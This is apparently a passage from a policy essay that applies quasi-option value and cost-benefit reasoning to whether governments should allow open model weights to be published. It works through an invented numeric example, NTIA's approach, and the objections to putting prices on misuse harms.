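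An invented example shows how this works for model weights. Publishing a new class of models brings $1 billion of benefits in each of two years. There is a 20% chance that the models are dangerous, in which case they cause $8 billion of harm in the second year, once criminals have learned to use them. A year of testing would reveal whether they are dangerous.

| Decision | If the models are safe (80%) | If they are dangerous (20%) | Average |
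|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +$2 billion | −$6 billion | +$0.4 billion |
| Hold for a year, then publish only if safe | +$1 billion | $0 | +$0.8 billion |
| Never publish | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An analyst who compares only the first and last rows will find a gain of $0.4 billion and allow publication. Holding the models for a year is worth $0.8 billion, twice as much, even though it gives up half the benefits of safe models. All of this is quasi-option value. Without the testing, publishing in the second year would lose $0.6 billion on average, so the best choice would be never to publish the models, which is worth nothing.

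Arrow and Fisher argued for delaying development, and the equivalent here is delaying publication. NTIA instead proposed delaying restrictions, which let developers keep publishing models, an irreversible step, while officials studied the consequences. Its plan preserved the option to restrict future models but gave up that option for every model published in the meantime.

### When the argument favours publication

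NTIA may still have been right, because irreversibility changes the decision only within a certain range of risk. In the example, if *p* is the chance that the models are dangerous, publishing now is worth 2 − 8*p* billion dollars and holding them is worth 1 − *p* billion. Publishing is better if the chance is below about 14%. An analyst who ignored learning would allow publication up to 25%, so the quasi-option value changes the decision between those two figures. If officials in 2024 thought the models of the time had a 2% chance of being this dangerous, they were right to let developers publish them. NTIA didn't give a probability, but its finding that current models offered no extra help with weapons suggests that it thought the chance was low.

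It also matters whether officials can learn about the models without releasing them, since NTIA feared that a ban would cut off evidence. Suppose a year of private testing might not settle whether the models are dangerous, and officials would keep holding them back if it didn't. Holding is then worth $0.8 billion times the chance that the testing settles the question, so it beats publishing only if that chance is above 50%. If officials could learn only by releasing the models, they would have no reason to hold them. But NTIA's own plan to test closed models as an early warning suggests that officials could learn a good deal without publication.

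Restrictions can have lasting effects too. The OECD says that the costs of a policy, in general, may be as irreversible as the damage it is meant to prevent. Even if a government lifts a ban on publishing weights, researchers who moved abroad may not return, and start-ups that the ban prevented may never open. In the example, publishing becomes the better choice if a one-year hold causes more than $0.4 billion of lasting losses like these. Rules can also remain after they stop being useful, because companies that benefit from them will lobby to keep them.

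Holding also achieves less if a foreign developer will publish an equivalent model within the year.

Officials also have options between publishing the weights and withholding them. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that some conclusions about option value change when development can be partial. A developer could give the weights to approved researchers first and to the public later. That would provide much of the evidence NTIA wanted, but a partial release can easily become a full one. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model as proof that limits on who may use a model are hard to enforce. Meta offered it to approved researchers in 2023, and the weights soon circulated publicly.

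The best defence of NTIA's approach is that officials can make a new decision for each generation of models. Letting developers publish a fairly harmless model in 2024 left the government free to restrict a dangerous one in 2026. But this works only if officials can act between the first signs of danger and the release of an open model with the same ability. That gap is now about four months for general ability, while an ordinary federal rule with public comment usually takes more than a year.

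The June 2026 directive shows that the Commerce Department can move much faster against a named company. But the department would have to know about a dangerous open model before the developer published it, and the White House's testing scheme won't provide that warning while American open models are exempt.

### Should officials price these harms at all?

One objection to pricing misuse harms is false precision. A minister who reads that a restriction has net benefits of $340 million may not notice that the true figure could easily be ten times larger or be negative. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese criticised even the use of a single discount rate on these grounds, though discount rates are far better understood than the odds of an AI-assisted epidemic.

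Prices are also easy to manipulate. In the $2 billion rule example, the required probability could vary by a factor of 100 depending on the assumed number of deaths, so supporters and opponents could each get the answer they wanted without falsifying anything.

More fundamentally, people don't always agree on what counts as a harm. NTIA observed that some effects of AI may be harms to some people and benefits to others. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, regard it as a benefit that many developers, rather than one company, can decide what a model may say. Someone who mainly worries about abusive content could regard the same freedom as a harm. Surveying both groups and averaging their answers wouldn't settle their disagreement.

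The main reply to officials who refuse to put a price on harm is that their decisions still imply one. Suppose one agency rejects a rule that would save lives at $5 million each, while another adopts a rule that saves them at $50 million each. Spending the same money on the first rule would have saved ten times as many people, but this is hard to notice if neither agency publishes the value it places on a life. NTIA listed the "explicit and repeated evaluation of values" among the ways to make decisions under deep uncertainty, but didn't apply that advice to its own choice between openness and restriction.

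Officials can also manipulate an analysis that has no numbers. They can call a risk "substantial" or "speculative" to suit the conclusion, and critics have nothing to recalculate. When the Center for Data Innovation published its €31 billion estimate for the AI Act, CEPS could show where the estimate went wrong because the Center had explained its method. Murray and colleagues defend their uncertain cybercrime estimates for much the same reason.

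On balance, the case for pricing deaths, injuries and stolen money is strong, as long as the analyst publishes ranges and the assumptions behind them. Officials already value such losses in other rules. The case is much weaker for dignity, free expression and the distribution of power over AI, because pricing them would hide a disagreement about values. The worst approach is to price only one side of the comparison, because readers will give more weight to a compliance cost in dollars than to a harm described in words.
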